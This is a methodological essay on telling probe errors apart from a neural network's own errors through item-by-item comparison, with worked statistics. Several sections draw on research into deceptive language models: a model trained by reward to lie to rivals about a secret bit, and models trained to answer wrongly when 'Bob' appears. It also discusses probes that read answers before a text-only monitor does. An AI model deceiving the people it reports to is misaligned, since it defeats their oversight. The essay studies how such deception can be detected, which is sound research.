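# Matching a Probe's Errors to a Network's Own Errors, Item by Item

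## Is the probe wrong, or the network?

A probe is a small model, often linear, that researchers train to predict a known fact from a neural network's internal activity while the network itself stays fixed. The fact may be a word's part of speech, the contents of a square on a game board, a city's latitude or the date of a death. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, dates the method's first flourishing to 2016–2019, when researchers were asking whether the layers of language networks carried such things as syntactic categories and sentence length. When a probe gives a wrong answer, it may have misread a network that represents the fact correctly, or it may have correctly read a network that represents the fact wrongly. One way to decide is to check, item by item, whether the network's own outputs are wrong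 on the same items as the probe, and in the way the probe's answers would predict.

### A square that reads as empty

Suppose a researcher trains a network on records of a board game in which players may put a piece only on an empty square. The network takes the list of moves so far and outputs a probability for every possible next move. Researchers have built networks of this kind for Othello and chess. The network never receives a picture of the board, so if it tracks which squares are full, it must compute this from the moves.

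To train a probe, the researcher picks a square, say D3. She runs the network on many move lists and, for each list, saves the network's activity at one layer as a vector. She then replays the moves on a real board and notes whether D3 is empty or holds a black or white piece. A linear probe has one set of weights for each of these three answers. It multiplies the saved vector by each set, adds a constant, and returns the answer with the highest total. Training adjusts the weights so that the answers match the real board as closely as possible. The researcher then scores the probe on move lists held out of training, usually by the share of correct answers.

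Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes probing with two functions. The network f maps an input x to an output ŷ and produces an internal representation f_l(x) at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a predicted property ẑ. For a quantity such as a latitude or a year, the probe is a regression, and its score measures how close the prediction is to the true value. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted regressions of this kind to places and dates in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*.

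After one move list in the held-out set, D3 holds a black piece, but the probe returns "empty". The move list is an *item*, an input on which the researcher can score both the probe's reading and the network's output. The probe's answer is the *decoded value*, and it is a *probe error* because it differs from the true value.

The network's output on the same item can also be wrong. D3 is full, so if the network gives a move there a probability typical of legal moves, that is a *behavioral error*. The *implied value* is what D3 would have to hold for the output to be right, which here is "empty". An item is a *co-error* when the probe and the output are both wrong on it. A co-error is a *content match* when the decoded value agrees with the implied value, as it does here. If the probe had returned "white", the item would still be a co-error but not a content match.

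### Why the score cannot assign the blame

The researcher trained the probe to fit the real board and scores it against the real board, so neither step uses what the network represents about D3. If the network represents D3 incorrectly and the probe reads that representation accurately, the probe loses accuracy. The score doesn't distinguish this loss from one caused by the probe's own errors.

Researchers have usually taken a probe's low score to mean that the network's representation lacks the property or doesn't hold it in a usable form, as Belinkov notes. Barez and colleagues allow that the probe may instead not be expressive enough to detect the property. For instance, a linear probe can fail where only a curved boundary separates "empty" from "full". The score also depends on the optimizer, the starting weights and the type of classifier, which *DirectProbe* (2021) lists among the factors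 that obscure what a representation contains.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, give the ambiguity an exact form. Let T be the true contents of the square and R the network's internal activity. Let p be the true probability of each content given that activity, and q the probability that the probe assigns. The probe's average loss, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the true answer, is then

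H(p, q) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the square before anyone looks at the network. I(T; R), the mutual information, is the amount by which the network's activity reduces that uncertainty. KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the probe falls short of the best possible reading of that activity. Zhu and Rudzicz used the equation to show that a good score can come from a rich representation or from a probe that has learned the task by itself. A bad score is ambiguous in the same way. If the three contents of D3 are equally likely, H(T) is about 1.58 bits. A loss of 0.30 bits could then mean that the activity fully determines the contents and the probe falls 0.30 bits short of the best reading, or that the probe is perfect and the activity leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty. It could also be a mixture of the two. The researcher can observe the loss but cannot compute I(T; R)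 or KL(p ‖ q) directly.

Even if we knew I(T; R), we could not tell from it whether the probe or the network made a particular error, because it is an average over all items. It also can't distinguish items on which the network encodes nothing about D3 from items on which it encodes something false about D3, since both lower its value.

### Four sources of a wrong reading

The simplest explanation for a wrong readout is a poor probe. The network's activity encodes "black", but the probe reads "empty", either for one of the reasons above or because it was trained on too few games. Researchers can easily check part of this by training *split-half probes*, two probes of the same kind, on separate halves of the data. Errors that come from the particular games used in training will mostly differ between the two. An error that both make has a more consistent cause, which may still lie in the probes,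 since both are linear.

The second source is *absent information*. The network encodes no value for D3 on this item, so the probe's answer and the network's output can only be guesses.

In the other two cases, the network encodes a false value. On Fred Dretske's account of information, a state carries the information that D3 is empty only if D3 *is* empty, so no state could carry it falsely, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out. But probing relies on a looser, statistical notion. Across many games, a certain pattern of activity goes with D3 being empty, and when that pattern occurs in a game where D3 is full, the network encodes a false value.

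The third and fourth sources differ in what the network does with the false value. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* divides a network at the layer of interest into an upstream part, which produces the internal state, and a downstream part, the *readout*, which turns that state into an output. On Harding's account, an incorrect representation typically leads the readout to process the input as though it had a label it lacks. In her invented example, a language network marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the network has classed "waltzes" as a verb. A *misrepresentation* is a state that carries a definite but false value, which the network uses as if it were true.

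But the readout may also ignore the false value, or take the contents of D3 from some other part of the network's activity. Networks carry some information that their outputs hardly depend on. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language network's representations. Removing a property that probes could read well did not always do much damage to the network's predictions. Presumably a network can also carry false values that its outputs hardly depend on.

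Each source predicts something about the network's output on the item where the probe failed:

| Source of the wrong reading | Network's output on the same item |
|---|---|
| The probe is poor | Right about as often as on any other item |
| The network encodes nothing about D3 | Often wrong, in whatever direction the readout defaults to |
| The network encodes "empty" and uses it | Wrong in one particular way: D3 gets the probability of a legal move |
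| The network encodes "empty" and does not use it | Right, if the readout gets the contents of D3 from elsewhere |

If the probe's reading is wrong but the network's output is correct, the probe may be poor, or the network may encode a false value that it doesn't use. A wrong output is more informative, because the kind of error can show whether the network encodes a false value or nothing at all. This test is imperfect, because if D3 is empty in most games, the probe and the readout may both default to "empty" when the network encodes nothing.

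### The inference and its two assumptions

There is no reason to expect a poor probe to fail on the same items as the network, and even less reason to expect it to return the same wrong value that the network's output implies. The researcher trains the network first and then fits the probe to saved activity, and the probe's answers never feed back into the network. Belinkov counts this disconnect among the main limitations of probing, because a probe's success is not evidence that the network uses the information the probe finds. When comparing errors, however, the disconnect is an advantage because a fault in the probe cannot cause a fault in the network's output.

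Suppose D3 holds a piece in 10,000 items. The probe is wrong on 200 of them, and the network treats D3 as playable on 300. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 6 items will be co-errors (200 × 300 ÷ 10,000). If the probe's wrong answers also split evenly between "empty" and the wrong color, about 3 of those 6 will be content matches. If a researcher found 150 content matches instead, a poor probe would be an unlikely explanation.

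This reasoning assumes, first, that only a shared wrong state makes the errors coincide. But some items may be hard for both the probe and the network. A very long game, or an opening that is rare in the training records, could degrade the probe's reading and the network's output separately. Both would then often be wrong on the same items without a shared wrong state. Separate errors are less likely to match in content, although they can if both fall back on a common default value.

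The second assumption is that the output depends on the state that the probe reads. Philosophers have debated a similar claim. Nicholas Shea holds that "correct and incorrect representation explains successful and unsuccessful behavior", and Harding follows him in expecting misrepresentation to explain failures. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) objects that this ties success too closely to correct representation. If a map of Toronto shows only the highways correctly, a driver who keeps to the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost every time. On the game board, the first case corresponds to a false "empty" that the readout never uses. The second corresponds to a true "black" that a faulty readout turns into an illegal move.

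Yetman is right about both cases, but because they make the probe and the output disagree, they are only a reason not to conclude much from a *missing* match. Neither would help a poor probe produce matches. Yetman also anticipates the reply that representation is relative to a task, and answers that this makes the account less general, since a map ought to help explain trips between any two points in the city. A researcher comparing errors can accept that loss of generality, because she needs only the narrower claim that this output, on these items, depends on what the network encodes about D3. A match doesn't show whether the output depends on the state the probe reads or on a second copy of the same false value elsewhere in the network.

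### A failure that its authors would not divide

Whether an error comes from the probe or the network is a practical question in current research. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied world models, networks that predict how a scene will change if an agent takes certain actions. They searched for legitimate starting conditions under which the predictions go badly wrong. Most of their work concerns LeWorldModel on two simulated tasks: PushT, in which an agent pushes a block toward a goal, and TwoRooms, in which an agent moves through two rooms to a target. LeWorldModel predicts future states as internal vectors, and the versions in the study had no decoder to turn those vectors back into images. The researchers used a probe to turn the vectors into positions, then compared these with the simulator's positions. Every prediction error they report for this model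 was therefore measured using a probe.

The paper reports the probe's own error on held-out samples. In TwoRooms it averaged 1.55 pixels (11 samples); in PushT it averaged 8.90 pixels for the block's position and 19.64 for the agent's (48 samples). In one TwoRooms case, changing only the agent's starting point raised the error in the predicted future position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels, while the probe's own error rose from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels. The paper concludes that the probe's error alone does not explain the failure, and for this one case the figures strongly support that conclusion.

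It is still incomplete, because the researchers measured the probe's own error on vectors that the network computed from real frames of the simulation, whereas the 89-pixel error comes from vectors that the network predicted. A badly wrong prediction may be unlike anything in the probe's training data, and nobody knows how accurate the probe is on such vectors. Shi and colleagues accept this. They claim only that the whole "world-model-to-state-readout pipeline" fails ("readout" is their word for the probe), and they decline to divide the failure into the model's part and the probe's part, which they call an "untestable decomposition". The failures recurred in repeat PushT tests with new random seeds, but they would also recur if the probe were consistently bad. To get evidence that didn't depend on the probe, the researchers turned to a different world model, DINO-WM, whose predicted visual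 features they could score directly.

Researchers can't tell from the LeWorldModel error scores whether an error comes from the probe or the network, because the position they score is the probe's reading. To separate the two, they would need a second output from the same network on the same item, one that can be wrong but doesn't pass through the probe. The board-game network's next-move probabilities are such an output.

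## Setting up the comparison

To compare the network's next-move probabilities with the probe's reading of D3, the researcher needs a rule for translating between probabilities and board contents. She must also decide where in the network to read, what to train the probe on and how many items to collect. A bad choice at any of these steps can produce meaningless matches or hide real ones.

### From output to implied value

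The researcher uses a separate set of games to measure how much probability the network usually gives to legal and illegal moves, then picks a cutoff between the two. If the network gives D3 more than the cutoff, D3 counts as playable and its implied value is "empty". She should fix the cutoff before she looks at the probe's errors, because a cutoff chosen afterwards could turn near misses into matches.

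A low probability is less informative. In Othello, a player may play on an empty square only if the new piece traps some of the opponent's pieces, so D3 can be empty and still illegal. In such a position, a low probability would be right whether D3 were empty, black or white. The rule therefore maps each output to the set of values that would make it right, and a co-error is a content match if the decoded value is in that set.

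Small sets are better because the probe is less likely to match them by chance. If a language model wrongly gives 1912 as the year of someone's death, the set contains one year. If it wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether the person died before 1900, the set contains every year before 1900, so almost any early date from the probe would count as a match.

### Does the fact determine the output?

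An output can also be wrong because of a fact that the probe doesn't read. If a language model overstates a person's age at death by ten years, it may have the wrong year of death or the wrong year of birth. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, give a condition for ruling out such cases. They studied fast models that pick an agent's next action from a supplied list without writing out any reasoning. When such a model picks wrongly, it may have misread what has happened so far, or it may have read everything correctly and chosen badly. To tell these apart, they asked each model factual questions about the same state, such as whether the last action succeeded or what the agent was carrying. They call these questions "probes", but they put them to the model as text and don't decode its internal activity.

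For a state s, let G(s) be the set of correct actions. Take a group of states s₁, …, sₙ in which the factual questions all have the same correct answers. The questions are *sufficient* for this group if

G(s₁) ∩ … ∩ G(sₙ) ≠ ∅

All the states in a group must share at least one correct action. If two states have the same answers to every question but no correct action in common, a model can answer every question correctly and still lack the information it needs to choose a correct action. A wrong action after right answers then doesn't prove that the model decided badly. Checking the states two at a time isn't enough. If the correct actions are {a, b} in one state, {b, c} in another and {a, c} in a third, every pair shares an action, but no action is correct in all three.

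The condition greatly affected what Li and colleagues could conclude. For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came after the model had answered every factual question correctly. The questions might have missed something the decision required, so these errors don't by themselves show bad decision-making. Li and colleagues therefore generated 1,200 states in which four facts and an ordered list of rules determine the correct action. On these, a commercial model called JEV chose correctly every time when it received only the facts, but 79.1% of the time when it had to work from the full record of events. In nearly all of its errors on these states, it had answered the questions about all four facts correctly, so the only remaining explanation is that it failed to use them. On real states, by contrast, giving JEV the correct answers to the original questions raised its accuracy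 by only 4.0 points. In a simulated household, giving it the next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16.3 points, so the original questions had left out much of what the decision needed.

To apply the condition to a decoder, the researcher groups items by the true value of the probed fact and checks whether one output is right for the whole group. The condition holds when D3 is full, because a low probability for D3 is then right in every position. The condition fails when D3 is empty, because a move there is legal in some positions and illegal in others. She should therefore look for behavioral errors only among items in which D3 is full.

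Matching errors requires one more step, because the researcher wants to predict the output from a false value. If the network encodes D3 as empty when it is full, it should give D3 the probability of a legal move only if the rest of the board would make the move legal. The researcher can keep only the items in which D3 would be legal if it were empty. Alternatively, she can train a probe for every square and work out the legal moves from the whole decoded board, which also accounts for errors the network makes about neighboring squares. Either way, passing the test shows that the fact can determine the output, but not that the model uses it, as Li and colleagues say of their own condition.

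### Where in the network to read

A network of this kind processes its input as a series of tokens, which are moves in a board game and words or parts of words in a text. Each layer produces one vector per token. The network computes its output directly from the last layer's vector at the latest token, so a probe trained on that vector may just read the output. Such a probe would return "empty" whenever the network is about to give D3 a high probability, and its errors would match the network's errors regardless of what the earlier layers encoded about the board.

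*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much the layer matters. In its experiment, a language model reads a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its instructions. It should report the bit truthfully to a speaker who claims to be an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained linear probes to decode the true bit using only the ally trials, then tested them on rival trials. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random trial with a 1 above a random trial with a 0. Perfect ranking scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and perfectly reversed ranking scores 0.

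Jayabahu trained one model, a version of Gemma-2-9B, by reward to play this game, and it answered falsely on every rival trial. Probes at earlier layers ranked those trials perfectly by the true bit. Probes at the final layer, trained on the same trials and labels, had an average score of 0.006 over three training runs, which means they ranked the rival trials almost perfectly in reverse. Jayabahu also drew new letters to stand for 0 and 1 on every trial, so the probes could not have succeeded by reading the letter the model was about to give, though they could still have read the answer it stood for.

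In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually returned the right answer regardless of the model's output.

A probe can also be applied too early. Jayabahu's model received the bit in its prompt, so a probe at an early layer may have read a retained copy of the input. But the board-game network has to compute the contents of D3 over several layers. Until it has, the probe's errors mostly reflect an unfinished computation, and there is no reason for them to match the output. The right layer is one where the network has computed the fact but not yet settled the output.

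Positions in which D3 is empty but illegal can help test whether a probe reads the board or the network's coming output. The network gives D3 a low probability both in these positions and in those where D3 is full, so a probe that reads the output should confuse the two, while one that reads the board should return "empty" whenever D3 is empty but illegal.

The same problem arises with language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. On the general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Redux, the probes predicted the answer accurately much earlier than a monitor that only read the text. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, both started near chance and improved at about the same rate. The output may therefore already be settled early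 in the text, especially on easy questions.

The researcher should choose the layer and position using only items that the network gets right. If she tried every layer and kept the one with the most matching errors, she would overstate how closely the probe's errors match the network's.

### How a probe trained on the truth can hide an error

The researcher can train the probe to predict either the true value or the network's own answer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tried each in turn on a model doing addition. Both targets have a serious flaw for comparing errors if the training items include the network's mistakes.

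A probe trained on the network's answers learns to reproduce the network's errors, so a match is expected. The argument from matching errors therefore requires training the probe without using the network's output.

A probe trained on the truth can learn to correct the network's errors. Suppose a language model encodes latitudes correctly except in one region, where every latitude is 5 degrees too high, and its answers follow what it encodes. Let t be a city's true latitude, v the encoded latitude, and r a number that is 1 for cities in the region and 0 for all others. Then v = t + 5r. If the model's activity carries v and r along separate directions, a linear probe can use both:

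ẑ = a·v + b·r + c

Fitting the probe to the true latitudes of all cities gives a = 1, b = −5 and c = 0, so ẑ = t. The probe subtracts the 5 degrees and is right about every city, while the model's answers are 5 degrees off throughout the region. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model encodes the right latitudes but fails to use them.

Now suppose she trains only on cities that the model gets right. For these r is always 0, so the data don't constrain b, and the usual penalty on large weights sets it to 0. The probe becomes ẑ = v. Applied to the region, it returns latitudes that are 5 degrees too high, as the model's answers imply. The remedy is therefore to train the probe on items the network gets right, then apply it unchanged to items the network gets wrong. On the training items, the truth and the network's answer are the same, so she doesn't have to choose which to use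 as the label. This is impossible if the network gets every item wrong.

There is some evidence that probes trained on correct labels learn more about a task than the network's own readout uses. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) compared such probes with the answers of a language model, GPT2-XL, and notes that the probes had many labeled examples while the model answered without any. When the model was also trained on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers were 6.9% and 4.0% more accurate than the probes on two datasets, while the probes were still 1.7% more accurate on a third. Much of a probe's advantage over a model's answers may therefore come from the probe's training.

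*Inside-Out* (2025) used a version of the remedy to look for facts that language models encode but don't output. It kept only questions that the model answered correctly when it always chose the most likely next token, and used those answers as the correct examples. For each question, it then sampled more varied answers until one was wrong, and used that as the incorrect example. The reasoning was that a probe trained on a mixture of questions might learn to detect whether the model encodes the answer to a question at all, instead of whether a given answer is correct.

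However, a consistent distortion is not always an error, because the readout may correct it too. In *Attractive serial dependence overcomes repulsive neuronal adaptation*, Sheehan and Serences (2022) asked six people in a brain scanner to remember the tilt of a striped pattern, and trained a decoder to predict the true tilt from activity in the visual cortex. The decoded tilts shifted away from the pattern on the previous trial, with a fitted amplitude of 14.5 degrees in one visual area, while the participants' reports shifted toward it by 3.5 degrees. A decoder trained on a separate task, in which people only looked at the patterns, showed the same shift away. Training on the true tilt had not removed the distortion, presumably because its direction changed with the preceding pattern. Sheehan and Serences explain the participants' reports by proposing a readout that accounts for the distortion.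 If this happened in an artificial network, the probe would make errors that the output doesn't share.

### Swap errors

Neuroscientists have used the remedy to study *swap errors*, in which someone trying to remember several items reports the wrong one. For example, a person sees a red square and a blue circle, is asked for the color of the square, and answers "blue". The implied value is easy to determine because it is the color of the other item.

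Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024), in *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, developed the method on two macaque monkeys. A monkey saw two colored squares, one above the other. After a delay, a cue indicated which square's color to report, and after a second delay the monkey looked at the matching color on a color wheel. The wheel's rotation changed on every trial, so the monkey could not form an eye-movement plan for the decoder to read until the wheel appeared.

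Alleman and colleagues first used the monkeys' responses to estimate the probability that each trial was correct, a swap or a guess. They then fitted a linear model that predicts brain activity from the two colors and their positions, using only trials that were probably correct. For each trial left out of the fit, the model gave two predicted patterns of activity, r_right for the colors in their true places and r_wrong for the colors exchanged. The last step places the observed activity r on the line between the two patterns. With r_right as the starting point, the score is

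x = (r − r_right) · (r_wrong − r_right) / ‖r_wrong − r_right‖²

The measure is 0 when the brain activity matches the right contents and 1 when it matches the wrong ones. The same calculation works for other wrong patterns. For instance, after the cue, the brain might treat the unwanted color as the target ("misselection") or treat the cue as pointing to the other square.

In the half second before the cue, swap trials were no closer to the exchanged pattern than correct trials in one monkey (a difference in x of −0.03 to 0.08) and slightly closer in the other (0.01 to 0.17). In the half second after the cue, they were closer to the misselected pattern in both monkeys (0.08 to 0.21 and 0.05 to 0.22). Alleman and colleagues conclude that most swaps arise when the brain selects an item from a largely correct memory.

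Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting Up for Failure*, applied this analysis to artificial recurrent networks, which update the same units at every time step. Networks trained only to do the task well made no swap errors, even when the researchers added noise or moved the items closer together. So they trained networks of 16 units to reproduce a realistic spread of responses, including swaps, using artificial data from a statistical model of human errors. Each trial consisted of two colors, a delay of 15 time steps, a cue, and a second delay of 40 steps, during which the network gradually formed its answer.

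The output was a fixed projection of the network's activity onto a plane, and the angle in that plane gave the reported color. Radmard and colleagues analyzed only the activity that the output does not read directly, which lies at right angles to the plane. They fitted linear decoders to non-swap trials and placed the swap trials on the lines between the correct contents and each kind of incorrect contents. As in the monkeys, the swaps arose in the second delay, after the network had stored the two colors correctly.

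The finding about storage is more secure, because the network could not have selected which color to report before the cue. In the second delay it was already computing its answer, and activity at right angles to the output plane can still carry a copy of that answer. A wrong color decoded from that activity may therefore be a wrongly selected memory, a decision already made, or both. The study also shows that a researcher who probed only the first delay would find the right colors on swap trials and no match with the network's errors.

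Matching errors item by item is more demanding than these comparisons. Alleman and colleagues compared the average score on swap trials with the average on correct trials. After the cue, the two averages differed by roughly 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference is enough to show that swap trials differ as a group, but not to classify single trials with any confidence. Researchers who study artificial networks can record every unit without measurement noise, so they can reasonably expect to decode single items better.

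### What correct items cannot teach the probe

Training a probe on correct items also leaves it unclear what the probe has learned to read. In Jayabahu's game, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are the same on every ally trial, which he calls "perfect aliasing". A probe trained on those trials may have learned to read either one. On rival trials the two are opposites, so the probe's scores for the true bit and the prescribed answer always add up to 1. The final-layer score of 0.006 for the true bit is therefore also a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

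To someone comparing errors, the final-layer result would look like an almost perfect content match. The probe reads the wrong bit on nearly all rival trials, and it is the same wrong bit that the model reports. But the true bit was still there. When Jayabahu trained a probe on ally and rival trials together, labeled with the true bit, it scored 1.000 on the same final-layer activity. (It also had about twice as many training examples, so the extra data may explain part of the gain.)

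This second probe isn't conclusive on its own because, like the latitude probe, it can learn to correct a consistent error. The earlier layers are more informative. At those layers, the probe trained on ally trials returned the true bit on rival trials, so the error had not yet appeared. If the network had misrepresented the bit from the start, the same probe would have returned the false bit there too. Training on correct items therefore works only when the probe is applied at a layer where the output isn't yet determined.

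A probe can also be highly accurate on the items a network gets right and still misread the network's errors. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, he compared two probes, one trained on ally trials with that wording and one trained on ally trials with a different wording. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A researcher comparing several conditions should use the same probe throughout and check that split-half probes agree on the network's errors as well as on the items it gets right.

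### Separate items, and enough errors

If the probe trains only on items the network got right, all the network's errors are new to it. The correct items used for comparison must also be new to it. Otherwise the probe will do better on them simply because it trained on them, and its errors will cluster on the network's errors for that reason alone. Alleman and colleagues avoided this by leaving out one correct trial at a time and refitting the model without it.

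A random split may not be enough, since two positions from the same game share most of their pieces. Jayabahu notes the same problem with his own random split, in which similar prompts could fall on both sides. Assigning whole games to training or testing is safer, as Li and colleagues did with games, users and code repositories. Even so, 56 of their test records had inputs that also occurred in the development set, according to an audit of their data.

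The comparison also needs a network that makes enough errors. Suppose the network errs once in 10,000 items, the researcher tests it on 10,000 items, and the probe is wrong on 200 of them. There is a 37% chance that the network makes no errors. If it makes one, a poor probe would produce a co-error by luck 2% of the time, and one item is too few to estimate how often the errors coincide. To expect 100 behavioral errors, she would need a million items. At the same probe error rate, about 2 of those 100 would be co-errors by luck, so 30 or 40 co-errors would be hard to attribute to luck.

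Statistical measures of agreement fail in the same way. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) examines Cohen's kappa, a common measure that gives agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. Kappa is 1 when two sets of errors coincide exactly and 0 when they coincide as often as chance predicts. It is undefined if neither side makes an error, and 0 if only one side does. Very different error rates also limit how high it can go. With 200 probe errors and a single behavioral error in 10,000 items, kappa cannot exceed about 0.01, even if the single error is a co-error. With 300 behavioral errors, as in the earlier D3 example, it could reach 0.80. Klein and colleagues also found that the 95% confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, and wider if the error rates are very low or very high.

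When real errors are this rare, mistakes in the answer key can outnumber them. The audit of Li and colleagues' data found conflicting labels in 42 of 59,234 test records, or about 7 in 10,000. In another 303 records, the key named a different object from the one in the text, and the four strong models tested nearly always gave the object in the text. Such mistakes are especially harmful here because they can create false matches. If the key has the wrong latitude for a city while the probe and the network both have the right one, the researcher will record a co-error and a perfect content match. A researcher studying board games can get nearly flawless labels by replaying the moves, but one studying places or dates should check each apparent match against a second source.

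The researcher can get more errors by choosing harder items, such as long games, or by using a copy of the network saved early in training. She can also train a network to err, as Radmard and colleagues did, but this can change the kind of error she studies. The models that Mallen and colleagues trained to answer wrongly for "Bob" mostly still encoded the right answer, so she would learn little from their errors about how a network comes to encode a false one.

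## Measuring how far the errors match

The simplest way to compare the errors is to count the items that both the probe and the network get wrong. Stronger measures also compare the wrong values they give or, for quantities such as years, the size and direction of each error.

In an invented example, a language model answers questions about 1,000 people who died between 1850 and 1909, choosing the decade of each death from a list of six. A probe reads the decade from the model's activity at a middle layer. The model's answer is itself a decade, so the implied value is that decade. The probe is wrong about 120 people, the model is wrong about 100, and both are wrong about 40.

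### Errors on the same items

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 820 | 60 | 880 |
| Probe wrong | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The probe and the model are both right or both wrong on 86% of items. Most of this agreement is expected because each is right about nine times in ten. If their errors were independent, they would still agree on 80.4% of items, and we would expect 12 co-errors (120 × 100 ÷ 1,000).

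Two standard measures allow for this. Let p be the share of items on which the probe is wrong (0.12), b the share on which the model is wrong (0.10), and c the share on which both are wrong (0.04). The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, in which 1 marks an error:

φ = (c − pb) / √(p(1 − p) · b(1 − b)) = 0.028 / 0.0975 ≈ 0.29

Cohen's kappa starts from the rate of agreement instead:

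κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.860 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.29

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used kappa in this way to compare the errors of people and image-recognition networks, calling the result *error consistency*. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. Pairs of networks were much more consistent, with a kappa as high as 0.793 for two networks of different designs. Two people have no internal state in common, yet their errors were slightly more consistent than those of the probe and the model in the example, so a kappa of this size does not by itself show a shared internal state.

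Phi and kappa are close here because the two error rates are close. If the probe were wrong on 400 items and the model on only 20, and all 20 were co-errors, phi would be 0.17 and kappa 0.06. Both values look weak, although the chance of all 20 being co-errors if the errors were independent is about 1 in 90 million. A researcher should therefore report the four counts in the table along with either measure.

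For equal error rates, Klein and colleagues interpret kappa as the share of items on which one side would have to copy the other's result, right or wrong, if the results on all other items were independent. A kappa of 0.29 is therefore about what we would see if the probe copied the model's result on 29% of items.

### Allowing for difficulty

Forty co-errors against an expected 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the expected number assumes that all items are equally hard. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people are obscure, and the probe and the model are each wrong about 80 of them. Of the 800 better-known people, the probe is wrong about 40 and the model about 20. If the errors are independent within each group, we should expect 32 co-errors among the obscure people (80 × 80 ÷ 200) and 1 among the others (40 × 20 ÷ 800). The total is 33, so shared difficulty can explain 21 of the 28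 co-errors above the original 12.

Suppose also that 38 of the 40 co-errors are about obscure people. Phi is then about 0.13 within the obscure group and 0.04 within the better-known group, but 0.29 when the two groups are combined.

The researcher can use a *permutation test* to check whether luck could explain the remaining 7. She keeps the probe's results in place and shuffles the model's results among the people within each group. This breaks any link between the probe and the model on particular people but preserves both error rates in each group. She counts the co-errors after each of 10,000 shuffles. In this example, the counts would average 33, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and about 3% would reach 40. If she shuffled everyone together, the counts would average 12, with a standard deviation of about 3.1, and would practically never reach 40.

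Even the 3% may be too low, because two groups are a crude measure of difficulty. Suppose the 200 obscure people consist of 100 very obscure people, of whom each side gets 56 wrong, and 100 less obscure people, of whom each side gets 24 wrong. If errors were independent within these smaller groups, we would expect about 37 co-errors instead of 32, and the unexplained excess would shrink from 7 to about 2.

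Dividing the items more finely soon leaves too few in each group. A logistic regression can handle several measures of difficulty at once:

log odds(model wrong) = β₀ + β₁ · (probe wrong) + β₂ · x₂ + β₃ · x₃ + …

"Probe wrong" is 1 for a probe error and 0 otherwise. The x's are *covariates*, other features of the item such as how often the person's name appears in the training text, the true decade, or the length of the question. The number e^β₁ is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a behavioral error rise when the probe is wrong and the covariates are held fixed. Without covariates, the odds ratio in the example is 6.8. When the regression includes whether the person is obscure, the ratio falls to about 1.7 (95% confidence interval about 1 to 3).

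The covariates should describe the item, not what the model does with it. Controlling for the model's confidence in its answer, for example, might remove the effect the researcher is trying to measure, because a false value inside the model could have lowered that confidence.

### Agreement on the wrong value

Shared difficulty can explain why the probe and the model err on the same items, but it less easily explains why they give the same wrong answer. Suppose they give the same wrong decade on 28 of the 40 co-errors, a content match rate of 70%. If all five wrong decades were equally likely, we would expect only 8 matches.

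Wrong answers are seldom spread evenly across the wrong options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on four-option questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among the three wrong options. The rate was even higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one option was attractive but wrong. These are separate models, so a probe can have a high match rate with a network without reading anything from the network's activity.

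A better estimate of chance uses each side's preferences among the wrong values. Let p_v be the probability that the probe gives the wrong value v when it is wrong, and b_v the same probability for the model. If they choose independently, the chance of a match is

p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … + p₅b₅

Suppose the probe and the network each choose the nearest wrong decade in 60% of their errors and each of the other four in 10%. For someone who died in 1903, the nearest wrong decade is the 1890s. The chance of a match is then 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40, so we should expect 16 matches in 40 co-errors. 28 or more matches would occur by luck about once in 8,000 tries.

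This result depends heavily on which wrong decades the probe and the model prefer. If the probe and the model each chose the nearest wrong decade 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, we would expect 26 matches, and 28 would be unremarkable. The researcher can estimate these preferences from the 80 items that only the probe got wrong and the 60 that only the model got wrong. She should give most weight to errors about obscure people, because most of the items both got wrong concern such people.

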